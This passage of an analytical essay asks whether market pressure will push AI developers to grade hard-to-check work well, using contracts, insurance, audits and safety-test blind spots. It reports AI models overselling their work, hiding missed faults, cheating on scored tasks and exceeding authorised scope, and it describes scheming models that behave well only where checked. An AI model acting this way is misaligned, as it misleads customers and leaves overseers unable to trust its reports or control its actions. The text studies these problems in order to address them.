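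Much of this disagreement is about whether skills learned on shorter tasks transfer to long projects. If they do, a developer can train on checkable tasks and let customers pay by results, so it has little reason to train on flawed scores or to build better graders for work that fails late. If long projects need their own training, a single outcome, such as a bank balance after several years, is far too little to learn from.

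The example also relies on an unusually clear result. A market entry can fail even if the plan was good. If nothing visibly fails, as with a tax opinion that no authority ever examines, waiting doesn't show whether the work was good.

### Faults that nobody reports

Another commenter in the same discussion expected the market to help more than Carlsmith did. The commenter had found two figures for how long certain chemical messengers in the brain take to be reabsorbed after their release, one near 1 millisecond and the other near 10. The commenter explained the difference by saying that one experiment had instead measured how quickly the chemicals leave the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so someone has to notice the hidden assumption that they measured the same thing. Ordinary science depends on people noticing such assumptions, so anyone who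 sells AI for science will want models that can do it.

Carlsmith agreed, but distinguished thinking of an idea from checking it. Once someone suggests that an experiment measured the wrong thing, another experiment can test that suggestion. He reserves the term "conceptual research" for work where neither experiments nor mathematics help much, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. People can judge such work only by thinking and arguing, and they have a weak record of reaching agreement.

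The commenter replied that checking fails even in ordinary science. When a model reviews a paper and points out a missing idea, a scientist can usually confirm the gap, but has nothing to confirm if the model reports that nothing is missing. Similarly, if one AI reviewer finds six of a contract's ten faults and another finds nine, a client who uses only one of them will be satisfied with either, because every fault listed is real. Buyers therefore reward reviewers for the faults they report but can't punish them for the ones they miss.

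A developer can measure how often a model misses mistakes by planting some. If it hides 20 mistakes in a set of contracts and the model finds 12, the model has missed 40% of them. For research, Carlsmith similarly proposes putting subtle errors into philosophical arguments and testing whether AI assistance helps people find them. This method only covers the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

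### Four ways a company might fix its own problem

AI developers use models for their own research as well as selling them, so they suffer directly when a model oversells its work. In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt lists four ways they might solve this problem for their own research and describes how each would affect safety research that is harder to check.

| What the company does | Effect on safety research |
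|---|---|
| Buys good scores and data for the easily checked tasks that matter to AI research | Little improvement, except in work that resembles ordinary AI research |
| Concentrates its research on goals that are easy to measure, and trains models to be extremely good at those | No help with work that is harder to check |
| Develops better oversight for tasks on which people largely agree | Helps with parts of it, but falls far short of letting AI run it |
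| Relies on methods that make good behaviour carry over from checked tasks to the rest | Solves most or all of the problem, unless the models are scheming |

A scheming model deliberately deceives its developers to gain power later. It could behave well on every task that people check and still not do the unchecked work honestly.

A company could use either of the first two approaches to remove its own bottleneck while leaving hard-to-check work unchanged. The market for training tasks seems to favor this outcome, since suppliers told Epoch AI that developers want work that is valuable and quantifiable. Rubrics and comparisons between attempts, which are part of the better-oversight approach, have worked on health questions and short stories. The last approach would help most, but experiments have found no good evidence that a disposition to work honestly carries over from checked tasks to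 unchecked ones.

Greenblatt also expects companies to train more on customers' real tasks, partly to fix the habits that annoy customers. But he warns that this could teach a model to care about whether anyone catches its tricks in the real world, over longer and longer periods.

### Greenblatt's forecasts and the months since

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

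These forecasts cover work that is as hard for next year's models as his own projects were for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Users will by then be giving models harder work, so a model could do much better on a fixed test and the forecast could still fail. The 70% forecast could also come true without much improvement in honesty, if other problems became more serious obstacles. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking may be almost as hard as doing the work.

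The year isn't over, and the evidence since April is mixed. METR found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which counts against the forecasts because, if Greenblatt is right, models' behavior should improve early on tasks with automatic scores. But one model from one company is weak evidence about the general trend, and Greenblatt's experience was mainly with Anthropic's models.

In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision shows that a developer will postpone sales because of some failures. However, a developer can check for the reported failure fairly easily by comparing a log of the files and systems an agent used with those it was allowed to use. Customers would also notice if an agent deleted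 their files or used a password without permission. A model that stays within its permissions but writes persuasive, poor market plans would pass such a test. The report doesn't establish whether OpenAI was mainly worried about losing customers, about legal trouble or about the harm itself.

Customers can build some protection themselves. Greenblatt estimates that his special instructions and AI reviewers solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Designing these checks took his own judgement, and he expects any particular check to work less well once a model is trained against it.

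### Paying for results

Customers who can't judge a market plan could pay based on its results. Suppose again that good plans succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, and that the manufacturer learns the result after a year. The table shows the developer's average revenue per attempt under three contracts, using the earlier example. In that example, 30% of the cautious developer's plans are good and the rest are obviously bad. With the flawed grader, 70% look good, but only 45% are good in the better case and 25% in the worse one.

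| Contract | Checkable tasks only | Flawed grader, better case | Flawed grader, worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for each plan that looks good | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 for each plan that succeeds | 18 | 37 | 33 |
| 300 for each success, and the developer pays 200 for each failure | 30 | 45 | 25 |

Paying only for success doesn't solve the problem, because bad plans sometimes succeed by luck and the developer still earns more by selling many of them. The contract with a penalty solves it. On average, a good plan earns 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 200 = 100 and a bad one earns nothing. The developer then earns exactly what it would if customers could judge every plan.

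A larger penalty would also give the developer a reason to pay for a better grader. If each failure cost the developer 250, it would lose an average of 30 on each bad plan. In the worse case, the model produces 45 convincing bad plans per 100 attempts, so a filter that caught all of them would be worth 13.5 per attempt.

Outcome pricing requires larger payments when the result is weaker evidence of the plan's quality. If good plans succeeded 52% of the time and bad ones 48%, a contract for a plan worth 100 would need to pay the seller 1,300 for a success and charge it 1,200 for a failure. Few companies would sign such a contract. The customer also affects the result, and one that collects money when the plan fails has less reason to carry it out well. Outcome pricing therefore suits work such as resolving customer complaints or collecting unpaid bills, where the result comes soon and depends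 mostly on the work.

### Insurers, courts and auditors

An insurer that covers losses from AI advice would see many customers' results at once. Suppose that in one year, clients of one developer make claims on 2% of their policies and clients of another make claims on 3%. A single client would not notice the difference, but an insurer with about 1,950 policies for each developer could detect it. The insurer could then charge the second developer's clients more, which would make the worse model more expensive to use. But by then, both developers would probably have replaced their models.

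A court case can penalise a mistake, and it also produces an unusually careful evaluation of the work. A judgment that explains why a legal opinion was wrong is the kind of label developers lack when they train models on new disputes. But courts examine only the cases that someone brings. Fear of liability might also lead developers to reward models for surrounding every answer with warnings, which makes the developer harder to sue but the advice less useful.

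Insurance and liability both depend on someone noticing a loss and connecting it to the work, so they fail for credence goods. A client who drops a good lawsuit because of bad advice never makes a claim, and the insurer's records make careless advice look safe.

Outside auditors can check a developer's grading before it leads to a loss. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, as when someone trusts a physics textbook because of its authors' reputation and the review it went through. An auditor could similarly examine how a developer grades market plans or legal memos. For example, it could pay experienced lawyers to re-mark 100 memos that the developer's grader had approved. At two hours per memo and $100 an hour, this would cost $20,000. If the lawyers rejected 40 of the memos, the real share of wrong approvals would probably be between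 30% and 50%.

Having lawyers audit the legal advice would expose a grader that is much worse than a good lawyer, but not a mistake that lawyers share. Customers who can't judge the advice may be equally unable to judge the audit. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

### Which work buyers will get graded well

Market pressure should produce good graders where buyers quickly learn that work has failed, as with software that has to run and spreadsheets that have to add up. It should also help with repeated decisions whose results arrive late but in large numbers, such as loans, sales forecasts and insurance claims, since companies already keep records of the results. Medical and legal advice will probably fall in between, because experts can recheck a sample and some mistakes lead to legal claims. Buyers are likely to neglect grading for one-off strategy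 decisions, advice that nobody ever tests, and harm to other people.

Parts of safety research can be measured, as software can, while other parts are closer to philosophy. An experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog made progress on the measurable part. AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception, and Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect score. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test with longer conversations. A company can pay for this kind of research and measure whether it is improving.

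The most important thing to grade, whether a very advanced AI is safe, has no such score. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure it by putting the AI where it could do serious harm and waiting. Researchers have to test something related, such as the AI's honesty in conversations, and judge how well the results carry over to the dangerous case. They then have to combine many such findings, which Bowkis and colleagues warn may share the same errors, especially if copies of one AI produced them all.

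Using several tests gives much less protection against a dangerous flaw if the tests share a blind spot. Suppose five tests each miss the flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five miss it in only 0.03% of cases. But if the flaw lies in a shared blind spot in 10% of cases, and the tests' other mistakes are unrelated, all five miss it in about 10% of cases. That is more than 300 times as often, even though each test still misses the flaw 20% of the time. Commercial products rarely force a developer to discover such a blind spot, because their failures are usually survivable and happen one at a time.

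Carlsmith thinks developers should first automate the measurable part of safety research, then use it to improve graders for the rest. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the model's help. A commenter in the discussion doubts that success on such tests would carry over to problems that people can't check, because an approach that only looks good to people can score as well as a good one on every problem they can check.
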